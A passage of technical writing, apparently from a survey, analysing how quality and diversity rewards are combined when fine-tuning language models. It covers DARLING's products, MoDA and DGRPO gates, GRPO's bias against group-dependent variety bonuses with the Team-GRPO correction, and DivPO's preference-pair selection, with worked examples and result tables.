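Li and colleagues multiply the quality score by the uniqueness score, which lies between 0 and 1, because the two have different scales. If a reward model's scores ranged from 5 to 15, for example, adding the uniqueness score would hardly change the ranking. With multiplication, the ranking doesn't depend on the units of the quality score, since doubling every quality score doubles every reward.

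Multiplication is still sensitive to where zero lies on the quality scale. Reward models that learn from comparisons learn only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave their preferences unchanged, but it could reverse the order of the products. Suppose one response has a uniqueness of 1 and a quality score of 1, and another has a uniqueness of 0.6 and a quality score of 2. The products are 1 and 1.2, so the second response wins. Adding 10 to both quality scores changes the products to 11 and 7.2, so the first wins.

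Negative quality scores cause a worse problem. Two responses with a quality score of −2 and uniqueness scores of 1 and 1/3 would get rewards of −2 and −0.67, so the more repetitive response would get the higher reward. DARLING's formula rescales uniqueness but not quality, so an implementation should check that the quality scores are positive. This problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where a correct answer's reward is its uniqueness score and a wrong answer has a quality of 0, so it gets no reward however unusual it is.

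Li and colleagues compared the product with a sum by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary prompts. For the sum, they first standardised both scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

| Result | Quality only | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | 48.7 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing (%) | 61.1 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
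| ArenaHard 2.0, hard prompts (%) | 33.9 | 32.7 | 31.1 |
| NoveltyBench, distinct answers | 2.08 | 5.23 | 5.49 |

The product did slightly better than the sum on AlpacaEval and NoveltyBench, and the two ArenaHard differences are within the margins of error. The quality-only column is harder to compare, because that run divided by the standard deviation and DARLING did not. Without the division, quality-only training scored 52.6% on AlpacaEval and 68.1% on creative writing, but gave only 2.28 distinct answers. So more than half of DARLING's gain in those two win rates is possible without rewarding uniqueness, while nearly all of its gain in variety depends on that reward. The comparison with the sum doesn't test Li and colleagues' main objection to sums, the difference in scale, because they had already removed that difference by standardising. Their remaining reason for preferring the product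 is convenience, since it needs no standardising or weights.

Scores that are multiplied together also have effective weights, but these depend on how much each score changes relative to its current value. Raising uniqueness from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the reward, while raising quality from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only an eighth. If one score is close to zero, as embedding distances often are, small changes in it can outweigh large changes in the other.

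Multiplying quality by uniqueness can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one when a prompt has only one right answer and the quality score isn't simply 0 or 1. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight give the right answer, with a quality of 0.9, and the eighth gives a wrong one, with a quality of 0.2. Each right answer differs from one of the seven others, so its reward is 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.13. The wrong answer differs from all seven, so its reward is 0.2. If all eight gave the same answer, every reward would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from differences in how well they explained it.

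*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a short hint for each prompt, and a second, fixed model uses the hint to answer. The paper multiplies six scores, each between 0 and 1, so that a hint earns a high reward only when every score is high. Three of the scores measure the quality and variety of the answers, and the other three measure the hints themselves.

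When the reward is the product of six scores, a hint that scores 0.8 on each gets a reward of 0.26. If one score drops to 0.4, the reward halves to 0.13, whereas a sum would fall by only a twelfth, from 4.8 to 4.4. The product is therefore a reasonable choice when a serious failure on any one measure should greatly reduce the reward, but it also gives a single unreliable score a lot of influence.

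### Paying for variety only above a threshold

Some rewards are much easier to earn than others. A gate deals with this problem, which changing the weights may not solve. In Liu and colleagues' maths experiments, keeping responses short was much easier than getting them right. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell at first.

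For the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses broke the limit. Only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. With GDPO, giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight had a steadier effect under this rule.

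Variety is often also the easier reward to earn, since a model can make a response unusual without making it good. OP-GRPO sums its reward components with no condition to prevent this. A response that lists one irrelevant opinion in clean format matches no references but still scores 0.5, with 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format. A response that covers one reference out of ten but repeats itself heavily scores 0.3. Rewarding uniqueness only when a response matches at least one reference would reduce the irrelevant response's score to 0.2, below that of the repetitive one.

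MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, gates its diversity reward with a separate threshold for each prompt. Before training, the initial model answers the prompt five times and a reward model scores the answers. The threshold is

τ = minimum + α × (maximum − mean)

where α controls how far the threshold lies above the worst answer. Suppose that the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and that α is 0.5. The mean is 5, so the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. A response that scores 3.6 can earn the diversity reward, while one that scores 3.4 can't.

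A threshold for each prompt makes sense because reward models give higher scores on some prompts than on others. A single fixed threshold could pass nearly every response to one prompt and exclude nearly every response to another. But five answers are a small sample, and one outlier can move the threshold far. If the scores were 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, the threshold would be 6, and four of the initial model's five answers would fail. If they were 2, 8, 8, 8 and 8, the threshold would be 2.6, and a response far below the model's usual standard would pass.

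MoDA also has a quality reward, which it adds to the gated diversity reward:

quality reward = μ × tanh((score − τ) / σ)

The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The constant μ sets the size of the reward, and σ, which grows with the gap between the initial model's mean and minimum scores, sets how quickly it rises. Improving a response that is below the threshold therefore still raises its reward. Far above the threshold, better quality adds almost nothing, so the ranking of responses depends mostly on the diversity reward.

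The gate gives a response either its full diversity reward or none of it. With MoDA's diversity weight of 100, a response at a distance of 0.15 from its nearest neighbour earns 15 points if it just passes and none if it just fails, so a small error in the reward model's score can add or remove all 15 points.

To test the gate, *Forty Shades of Blue* compares MoDA with versions that simply add quality and diversity. A diversity weight of 1 increased variety only modestly, partly because its effective weight is small, as even plainly different answers may be only about 0.15 apart on MoDA's scale. Weights of 10 and 100 increased variety much more, but accuracy on general tests fell when the model's instructions included the role numbers it uses to produce varied responses.

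MoDA was the most accurate version. The paper concludes that the gate makes the reward less sensitive to the choice of weight, but the ablation varies the weight only in the ungated versions. This shows that a plain sum is hard to tune, but it doesn't test how MoDA would perform with a different weight.

The gate also does not guarantee that quality holds up. After MoDA training, Qwen3-8B's quality score on NoveltyBench rose from 4.58 to 5.47 with its reasoning mode off, but fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with it on. With reasoning on, its responses also became far more varied, with their average embedding distance rising from 0.26 to 0.80. Quality may have dropped because a response needs only to pass the threshold to compete for the diversity reward. The benchmark may also measure quality differently from MoDA's reward model.

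A smoother gate avoids the cliff. Albalak and colleagues use one in Diversified GRPO (DGRPO), a method that they built as a baseline for comparison:

reward = gate × uniqueness, where gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − T) / temperature))

Uniqueness is a response's average embedding distance to the other responses in its group. The threshold T is −5 for every prompt, and the temperature is 1. A score of −7 gives a gate value of 0.12, a score of −5 gives 0.5, and a score of −3 gives 0.88. If an error moved a score from −5.1 to −4.9, the gate value would change only from 0.475 to 0.525. A lower temperature would make the gate steeper and closer to MoDA's.

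Well above the threshold, this gate also gives nearly the same value to every response. A score of 0 already gives 0.993, so a higher score can raise the reward by less than one per cent. A response with a score of 0 and a uniqueness of 0.31 would therefore earn a higher reward than one with a score of 10 and a uniqueness of 0.30. The product nominally weights quality and uniqueness equally, but if most responses score above 0, it works almost like a reward for uniqueness alone.

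Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DGRPO and with DARLING, which uses the reward model's score without a gate. They sampled 64 responses to each NoveltyBench prompt and had a larger language model judge their quality. Quality and average embedding distance are both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Quality | Average embedding distance | Distinct answers out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
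| DGRPO | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 |

DGRPO doubled the number of distinct answers and lost some quality, while DARLING gained quality and hardly changed variety. One would expect this if DGRPO's gate was open for most responses and quality differences dominated DARLING's product. But the two methods also differed in other ways. DARLING measured uniqueness with a classifier instead of embeddings and trained for ten passes through the data, compared with two for DGRPO.

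## Does the training algorithm deliver the variety the reward asks for?

No matter how a program combines the components, the total reward affects the policy only through GRPO's advantages, which are computed by subtracting the sample group's average reward. This is harmless when each reward depends on one response alone. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the subtraction changes what training maximises when a reward also depends on the other responses, as every measure of across-sample variety does. With two samples per prompt, it can remove the incentive for variety entirely.

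### Two samples per prompt

Suppose the reward is q(1 + λd), where q is a response's quality, d is the distance between the two responses and λ is the weight on variety. The two rewards are

r₁ = q₁(1 + λd) and r₂ = q₂(1 + λd)

Without division by the standard deviation, the first response's advantage is

A₁ = r₁ − (r₁ + r₂)/2 = ½(q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd)

and the second response's advantage is the negative of that.

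If both answers have a quality of 0.8 and λ is 2, two completely different answers (d = 1) get a reward of 2.4 each, while two copies of one answer (d = 0) get 0.8 each. But the advantages are zero in either case, because GRPO only compares the two answers in a pair with each other, and their rewards are equal.

When the qualities differ, the distance works against variety. With qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, the advantages are ±0.1 for copies and ±0.3 for completely different answers, so the policy moves towards the better answer three times as fast in the second case. A larger λ strengthens this effect. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation doesn't help, because with two responses it leaves only the sign of q₁ − q₂. If the reward is a sum, q + λd, the distance cancels and the advantage is (q₁ − q₂)/2 whatever λ is.

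### How a response affects its groupmates

In larger groups, some of the signal survives. Training changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. The gradients of these log-probabilities average to zero over the policy's own samples, so subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the response reduces noise without changing the expected update. This is the usual reason for subtracting a mean. But if a response changes the rewards of its groupmates, the group mean does depend on that response.

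GRPO's advantage can be rewritten as

A_k = ((K − 1)/K) × (r_k − average reward of the other responses)

Let own(y) be the reward that a response y can expect for itself, and let ext(y) be the total reward that its K − 1 groupmates can expect when y is in the group. On average, the update then credits y in proportion to

own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)

The gradient of the group's average reward would credit a response y with own(y) + ext(y). GRPO instead counts the effect on groupmates, ext(y), with the wrong sign, so a response can gain by lowering their rewards. This is the tournament in the paper's title. The older method REINFORCE, which has no group baseline, credits the response with just own(y).

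For a bonus that averages distances, the loss is easy to calculate. Call the average distance between y and a random response Φ(y). The response's own bonus is Φ(y) on average. Each groupmate's bonus averages K − 1 distances, one of which is the distance to y, so y contributes Φ(y)/(K − 1) to each of K − 1 groupmates, or Φ(y) in total. The correct credit is 2Φ(y), while GRPO gives

Φ(y) − Φ(y)/(K − 1) = Φ(y) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

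Dividing this by 2Φ(y) gives the fraction of the bonus that reaches the policy:

| Samples per prompt, K | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus that remains | 0 | 1/3 | 3/7 | 15/31 |

The share never reaches one half, however large the group is. In a very large group, each groupmate has a negligible influence on the mean, but the policy still gets no credit for the variety that a response brings to the others.

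A distance bonus would still get a positive weight at K = 2, where GRPO gives it none, if each response earned only its own reward and the target were no longer the group's average. That is a coherent alternative, and Gao and colleagues give an unbiased estimator for it.

### Does a reward without model parameters stay unbiased?

Anschel and colleagues argue that GAPO, their reward for rare answers in a group, is safe to use with GRPO. They say the estimator stays unbiased if the reward has finite values and independent noise and does not explicitly contain the policy's parameters. The reward may still depend on the sampled responses.

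In a small example, a policy answers "Paris" with probability p = 0.9 and "Lagos" otherwise. It answers twice, and each response gets a reward of 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. No policy parameter appears in this reward. The average reward is 2p(1 − p) = 0.18, and its slope with respect to p is 2(1 − 2p) = −1.6, so training should make "Paris" less likely. But the two rewards are always equal, so GRPO's advantages are always zero. Without a group baseline, the slope estimate averages −0.8, half the true value.

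The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The policy-gradient identity that Anschel and colleagues rely on holds for a reward shared by the whole group if training multiplies each response's gradient by the group's total reward. GAPO instead multiplies it by that response's own reward minus the mean, which leaves out the response's effect on the rewards of the others in its group.

GAPO nevertheless worked as intended. On eight-item lists that the model had not seen in training, it reduced Qwen2.5-32B's average Jensen–Shannon divergence from an even split (zero when two distributions match) from 0.43 to 0.06. The theory can account for this because almost half of the bonus remained with 32 responses per group, and when all valid answers are equally good, a bonus of that size still makes an even split optimal. The weakening of the bonus matters when a common answer also scores better.

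### The Team-GRPO correction

Gao and colleagues' estimator, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the group. If R(G) is the total reward of the group, and R(G without k) is the total after removing response k and recomputing the remaining rewards, the advantage is

A_k = R(G) − (K/(K − 1)) × R(G without k)

This is K times the change that the response makes to the group's average reward. The second term doesn't depend on response k, so it reduces noise without changing the expected update.

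Suppose a model is asked to name a city, and its four responses are Paris, Paris, Paris and Lagos. Each Paris response has a quality of 0.9, and the Lagos response has 0.5. The reward is quality plus 0.5 times the share of the other responses that give a different city.

| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Paris | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 1.067 | +0.017 | −0.2 |
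| Lagos | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0 | −0.05 | +0.6 |

GRPO makes Lagos less likely because that response's own reward is slightly below average. However, the three Paris responses get their bonus only because Lagos is in the group. Without Lagos, the group's average reward would fall from 1.05 to 0.9, so Team-GRPO makes Lagos more likely.

For rewards built from pairwise distances, the correction takes almost no extra compute. The program already has a matrix of distances, so for each response it only deletes one row and one column, without calling the reward model or the embedding model again. If a judge model scores the group as a whole, though, each group needs K extra judge calls.

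With two samples, removing one leaves a single response, so there is no distance to measure. Gao and colleagues then use r₁ + r₂ minus an estimate of that sum. The estimate for each response must not use that response, so they compute it from the other response and the rest of the batch. Compared with setting the missing distance to zero, this method reduced the mean squared advantage by a factor of 2.6 on real training batches.

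Team-GRPO's updates are noisier than those of RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. In exact calculations for one policy, the variance of Team-GRPO's updates was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO's with four or more samples, and 5.3 times with three. Using more prompts per training step reduces this noise but does not affect GRPO's bias.

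### When a larger weight is enough

A simpler remedy is to raise λ, the weight on the variety bonus. If a third of the bonus remains at K = 4, tripling λ should restore the full amount. In the city example, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 gives GRPO advantages of −0.15 for each Paris and +0.45 for Lagos. These are Team-GRPO's advantages multiplied by 3/4, so the updates differ only in size.

Gao and colleagues prove that this works for any symmetric pairwise bonus, which gives both responses in a pair the same amount for their distance. The multiplier is 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), which is 3 at K = 4 and 7/3 at K = 8. No multiplier works at K = 2, because the quantity being multiplied is zero.

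A reward that multiplies quality by distance is asymmetric. Two responses at distance d receive q₁d and q₂d, so the better one receives more. These rewards are the sum of an equal share for each response, (q₁ + q₂)d/2, and a transfer of (q₁ − q₂)d/2 from the worse response to the better. The transfer adds nothing to the group's total, so it should have no influence on the update. GRPO strengthens the transfer and weakens the equal share. A larger λ increases both parts, so in general no value of λ produces the right update.

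How much this matters depends on the measure of difference. Gao and colleagues calculated where each method would settle and expressed the group reward there as a percentage of Team-GRPO's:

| Reward | GRPO setting | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality × embedding distance | Default weight | 0.3 | 61 | 70 |
| Quality × embedding distance | Best weight | 11 | 89 | 96 |
| Quality × same-or-different label | Default weight | 0 | 88 | 93 |
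| Quality × same-or-different label | Best weight | 0 | 100 | 99.8 |

In Gao and colleagues' calculations for a classifier that returns only 0 or 1, as DARLING's does, the best weight closes almost the whole gap from K = 4 upwards. Their claim that no retuning can repair DARLING's kind of reward at any group size is therefore too strong for such a classifier. DARLING also used groups of eight, where the loss is moderate even without retuning, so its gains in variety are consistent with the theory. The same reward with two samples per prompt would probably not reproduce them.

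### Methods that already avoid the problem

SetPO, the method of Li and colleagues that scores a response by what it adds to the variety of the set, avoids the problem. It computes GRPO's normalised advantage from the task reward alone, then adds λ times the variety contribution, so the group mean is never subtracted from that contribution. Apart from a constant factor, the contribution is what Team-GRPO would compute for SetPO's measure of variety. The training signal therefore follows the measure, including its faults. In the example with a single Dakar response, SetPO would still favour the repeated cities.

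In the exact gradient that Chen and colleagues derive for DQO, every response's term contains the same log-determinant, computed from the whole group. This shared score would cancel at every group size if it were used as a GRPO reward. DQO's estimator instead subtracts from it, for each response, the log-determinant of the group without that response. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the response, so the estimator is unbiased, as Chen and colleagues state.

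DQO can run on top of GRPO. If an implementation also subtracts the group mean from these contributions, the log-determinant of the full group cancels because it is the same for every response. This leaves only the log-determinants of the groups formed by removing each response in turn. Under GRPO's credit formula, the expected update then maximises the log-determinant of groups of K − 1 responses. With four samples, the policy would learn to make three responses varied, which is a small change. With two, it would learn nothing about variety, since a single response always has the same log-determinant.

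Chen and colleagues' ablation includes runs with two samples. In mathematics, where they used GRPO, the share of distinct four-word sequences was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for training on the reward alone, which suggests that the variety term affected the policy. On an instruction-following task, where they used PPO, an algorithm with a learned baseline, the share was 0.62, compared with 0.64 for the reward alone, so there was no gain. These results are only weak evidence, because the measure captures differences in wording rather than meaning and each value comes from one setting.

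Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score sets of solutions to reasoning problems. For each prompt, the method does the following:

1. Sample N responses, and have a judge model group them by reasoning strategy.
2. Form every subset of n responses, where n is smaller than N.
3. Score each subset by its average correctness times its number of distinct strategies divided by n.
4. Subtract the average score of all subsets from each subset's score.
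5. Give each response the average of these values over the subsets that contain it.

Orney and colleagues prove that this estimates the gradient of the set score without bias, up to a constant. They exclude leave-one-out baselines because they want all members of a set to share the same credit. Unbiasedness doesn't require this exclusion, as Team-GRPO's formula shows. Their design requires N to be larger than n, so Poly-EPO can't train on pairs by sampling only two responses.

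Sharing credit can also make training favor a wrong solution. Suppose three of four solutions are correct and use one strategy, while the fourth is wrong and uses another. With subsets of three, the three correct solutions together score 1 × 1/3 = 0.33. Each subset with two correct solutions and the wrong one scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. The wrong solution therefore gets an advantage of +0.028, and each correct one gets −0.009. Orney and colleagues intend this effect, since a new strategy may need several failed attempts before it works. But the judge then has to distinguish a new strategy from a confused one.

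The Poly-EPO paper compares its method with GRPO plus a bonus for solutions in small clusters, using the same judge to form the clusters. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems with eight samples per problem. During training, the number of distinct strategies among correct solutions stayed roughly flat with the bonus and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. On test problems, the untrained model overtook the bonus-trained model in problems solved at as few as 32 attempts per problem. These results would be expected if the group mean weakened the bonus, but the two methods also define variety differently and the bonus has its own weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the group mean's effect.

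### Matching a population

The bias is easy to see in distributional pluralism because the target is known. One suitable reward for an answer is twice its share in the population minus the share of the other samples with the same answer. The average reward over the group is highest when the policy matches the population.

When there are two possible answers, each method multiplies the gap between their shares by a constant until one answer has 100%. For GRPO with K samples, the constant is 2(K − 1)/(K − 2). If 70% of people would tell a white lie and 30% would not, the gap is 40 points. With eight samples, GRPO multiplies it by 7/3 to 93 points, which gives a split of about 97 to 3. The table applies Gao and colleagues' formulas to this example.

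| Method | Says yes, K = 2 | Says yes, K = 4 | Says yes, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No group baseline | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Witness advantage, group mean subtracted | 100% | 80% | 73% |
| Team-GRPO | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The witness advantage comes from Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, who train models to sample from a distribution given in the prompt. They reward a response with

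2 × (target share of its answer − share of the other responses with that answer)

The reward is positive for answers that the group gives too rarely and negative for answers that it gives too often. It counts repetition twice as heavily as the previous reward, which makes up for the missing effect on groupmates. Arabi and colleagues prove that the expected update follows the true gradient before GRPO subtracts the group mean. After the subtraction, a bias term of weight 1/K remains that pushes the policy towards fewer answers. Gao and colleagues separately derive the same term for this reward from their general result.

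Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64, which would distort the 70:30 split only slightly, to 70.3:29.7. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 stated distributions, such as biased coins and the number of successes in repeated trials. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%. On 100 targets from five unfamiliar families of distributions, the median error beyond what sampling noise explains fell from 0.589 to 0.376.

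They also tried to make a shared score work. For one prompt, they drew 256 samples in four subgroups of 64, scored each subgroup as a whole and subtracted the average of the four scores. This gives nonzero advantages, but the median error on most of the training targets started and ended at 0.55. Avoiding the cancellation was therefore not enough, because each response also needed credit for its own answer.

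### Tests on trained models

Gao and colleagues first checked their predictions in a setting where they could read the policy exactly. Qwen3.5-9B chose among four options, and its reward was the option's quality (1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0) plus a bonus for differing from the other samples. With two samples, GRPO put all its probability on the best option, even when the bonus had five times its normal weight. Team-GRPO gave the best option a probability of about 54% and kept all four in use. GRPO with four samples and a tripled bonus reached nearly the same policy, as the multiplier predicts. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the summed error across the four probabilities was at most 0.018.

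They then trained the same model on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the distribution of answers in many countries. They prompted the model to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. Training used 32,372 question-country pairs, and the test used 1,154 pairs from 510 other questions. The error, which is the sum of squared differences between the model's answer shares and the population's, was 0.197 for the untrained model.

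| Method | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Witness advantage, group mean subtracted | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Poly-EPO, averaged over pairs | cannot run | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two samples, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's answers were the same. With four or eight samples, GRPO improved the model slightly but left it more than twice as far from the population as Team-GRPO did. By K = 8, the other corrected methods did about as well as Team-GRPO, which supports the explanation more than it supports Team-GRPO's particular estimator.

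The second test used open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench, which takes ten samples per prompt and uses a classifier to group those that a reader would consider equivalent. The distinct score is the number of groups. The utility score is a weighted sum of the samples' quality scores, in which a repeated answer counts as zero and each sample has 0.8 times the weight of the one before. If the weights add up to 1, ten copies of an answer rated 9 have a utility of about 2, while ten different answers rated 7 have a utility of 7.

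Gao and colleagues trained on 4,000 real user prompts with the reward q(1 + λD), where D is a response's average embedding distance from the other responses in its group and λ is 2. They ran three seeds for each method and tested on 400 prompts.

| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
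| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

GRPO's first sample was better at both group sizes, so a user who reads only one answer would be better off with the GRPO model. The two-sample formula predicts this, because a policy that learns only from quality moves towards its single best answer.

Team-GRPO mostly prevented a loss of variety and added little of its own. It raised the number of distinct answers by about 0.2 over the untrained model, so much of its gain in utility must come from better answers. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples. Team-GRPO gave six different primes, but the untrained model's samples counted as seven distinct answers.

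The training curves fit the claim that increasing the reward for variety can reduce variety. At K = 2, raising λ from 0.25 to 1 and then to 2 lowered the average distance between GRPO's training samples from 0.193 to 0.186 and then to 0.147. With Team-GRPO, the distance rose as λ increased. The two methods gave almost the same results at λ = 0.25, so the correction matters only when variety is weighted heavily.

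Two further checks make the difference more credible. GRPO had moved further from the starting model than Team-GRPO, which alone could have reduced variety, but at equal KL divergence Team-GRPO still led by 0.84 in utility and 1.12 distinct answers at K = 2. The training reward and the benchmark's scorer also came from the same family of models, so Gao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 group and score the answers to 100 prompts. By this measure, Team-GRPO's lead in utility was smaller (0.61 at K = 2 and 0.26 at K = 8), but its lead in distinct answers was larger (2.09 and 1.34).

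The work is a recent preprint. The two-sample algebra is hard to dispute because anyone can check it by hand, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is less certain. Both benchmark experiments used the same 9-billion-parameter model and omitted the KL penalty, which would have slowed the collapse. The most striking results come from K = 2, while the published diversity methods that Gao and colleagues list use groups of 8 to 64. A replication with eight or more samples, a KL penalty and a different model would be more informative about those methods than another demonstration with pairs.

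### Rewards computed inside one response

OP-GRPO's rewards avoid this problem because the coverage, uniqueness and format scores all come from the text of a single response, so one response cannot change another's reward. The group mean then only reduces noise, as intended. Even two samples would give a signal. If one response covers four of five reference viewpoints and the other covers two, their coverage rewards are 1.5 and 0.9, and their advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. The same holds for methods such as *Vector Policy Optimization*, which score several answers inside one response.

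A group mean could also distort MoDA's diversity score, because the score depends on the nearest other response. This case is less clear, though, because Gao and colleagues' theorem assumes that all responses in a group come from the same distribution, and MoDA gives each response a different role number.

To make OP-GRPO also produce variety across samples, a developer could add a bonus for differing from the other responses and apply Team-GRPO's formula to the total. For the parts of the reward that depend on one response, the formula reduces to comparing that response's score with the average of the others, so only the new bonus would need special treatment.

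## Can preference pairs favour variety without a separate reward?

GRPO can cancel a variety bonus because it compares every reward with the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and computes no reward or group average during training. A developer can still favour variety by choosing the pairs differently, giving some pairs more weight, or changing the loss.

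### How a pair trains the model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + a constant

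DPO assumes that people prefer response y_c to response y_r with probability σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log [π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)] − β log [π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)] )

Training widens the gap between the two terms in the brackets, but the preferred response doesn't have to become more likely. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, the gap also widens when both responses lose probability and the rejected one loses more. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair.

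A common way to build preference pairs is to sample several responses, score them, and pair the best with the worst. If five others are nearly as good as the best, they appear in no pair, and their probabilities change only as a side effect.

### Choosing unusual good responses

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change the choice of pairs. Their method, DivPO, does the following for each prompt:

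1. Sample N responses from the model.
2. Score each one with a reward model.
3. Take the range from the lowest score to the highest. Responses within ρ per cent of that range from the top form the chosen pool, and those within ρ per cent of it from the bottom form the rejected pool.
4. Prefer the most unusual response in the chosen pool, and reject the least unusual one in the rejected pool.
5. Train on this pair with the DPO loss.

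The threshold ρ works much like a quality gate in online training. When ρ is 0, DivPO picks the usual best and worst responses, and when it is 50, every response is in one of the pools. DivPO can measure how unusual a response is using the model's own probability for it, the frequency of its words in the pool, or a language-model judge.

Suppose a prompt asks for a city to visit and a reason. The table gives six responses with invented scores, and ρ is one third. The scores range from 3 to 9, so the chosen pool contains responses that score 7 or higher, and the rejected pool contains those that score 5 or lower.

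| Response | Quality score | Unusualness (−log probability) | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Paris, with a good reason | 9.0 | 2.0 | Chosen |
| B: Lisbon, with a good reason | 8.0 | 3.1 | Chosen |
| C: Lagos, with a good reason | 7.2 | 5.0 | Chosen |
| D: Rome, with a vague reason | 6.0 | 2.6 | Neither |
| E: Paris, with a false claim | 4.5 | 2.3 | Rejected |
| F: Lima, in a garbled sentence | 3.0 | 7.4 | Rejected |

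DivPO prefers C to E, while best-against-worst selection would prefer A to F. A is more common than F as well as better, so the model can reduce the loss partly by becoming more conventional. C is both better and rarer than E. However, DivPO does not reject F, the worst response, because it is unusual.

*Diverse, not Short* (2025), a later paper on selecting preference pairs, describes the pools as the top and bottom ρ per cent of the ranked responses. That rule would put only A and B in the chosen pool and make Lisbon the preferred city. The original rule uses the range of scores, so one outlier can change both pools. If F scored −9, the range would be 18, and every response that scored at least 3 would enter the chosen pool, including E with its false claim.

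### What DivPO achieved

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. In one, the model invented a person and gave a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in JSON, a structured text format. Valid output scored 1 and anything else 0, so all valid responses tied on quality. The pools for chosen and rejected responses therefore both contained every valid response, and the rejected persona was common but valid. To protect quality, the researchers added pairs that set valid outputs against invalid ones.

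The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs per model. Variety is the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. These DivPO runs used the frequency measure. In online training, the model generated new pairs at every step.

| Model | Variety (%) | Valid JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| DPO, offline | 20.4 | 99.3 |
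| DivPO, offline | 45.0 | 98.7 |
| DPO, online | 8.5 | 99.99 |
| DivPO, online | 54.1 | 99.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the percentage-point difference between online DivPO and online DPO. DivPO's variety was more than six times that of DPO.

Fewer than half of the untrained model's outputs were valid, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats, which raises its percentage of unique names. The untrained model produced about 1,390 different first names, online DPO about 1,160 and online DivPO about 5,190. DPO narrowed the output, but by less than the percentages suggest. The validity rule checked only the structure, so an invented city counted as much as a real one.

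The other task asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. For each of 5,000 training titles, Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 responses and scored them with ArmoRM, a reward model. They then tested 16 responses for each of 1,000 new titles. They used ArmoRM's scores to calculate the win rate against the untrained model. In these runs, they used the model's own probability to measure unusualness.

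| Training | Different words, out of at most 80 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5 |
| DivPO, ρ = 1 | 26.2 | 87.9 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10 | 34.3 | 84.1 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20 | 44.4 | 75.9 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30 | 54.3 | 67.7 |
| DivPO, ρ = 40 | 64.6 | 53.7 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50 | 72.1 | 39.7 |

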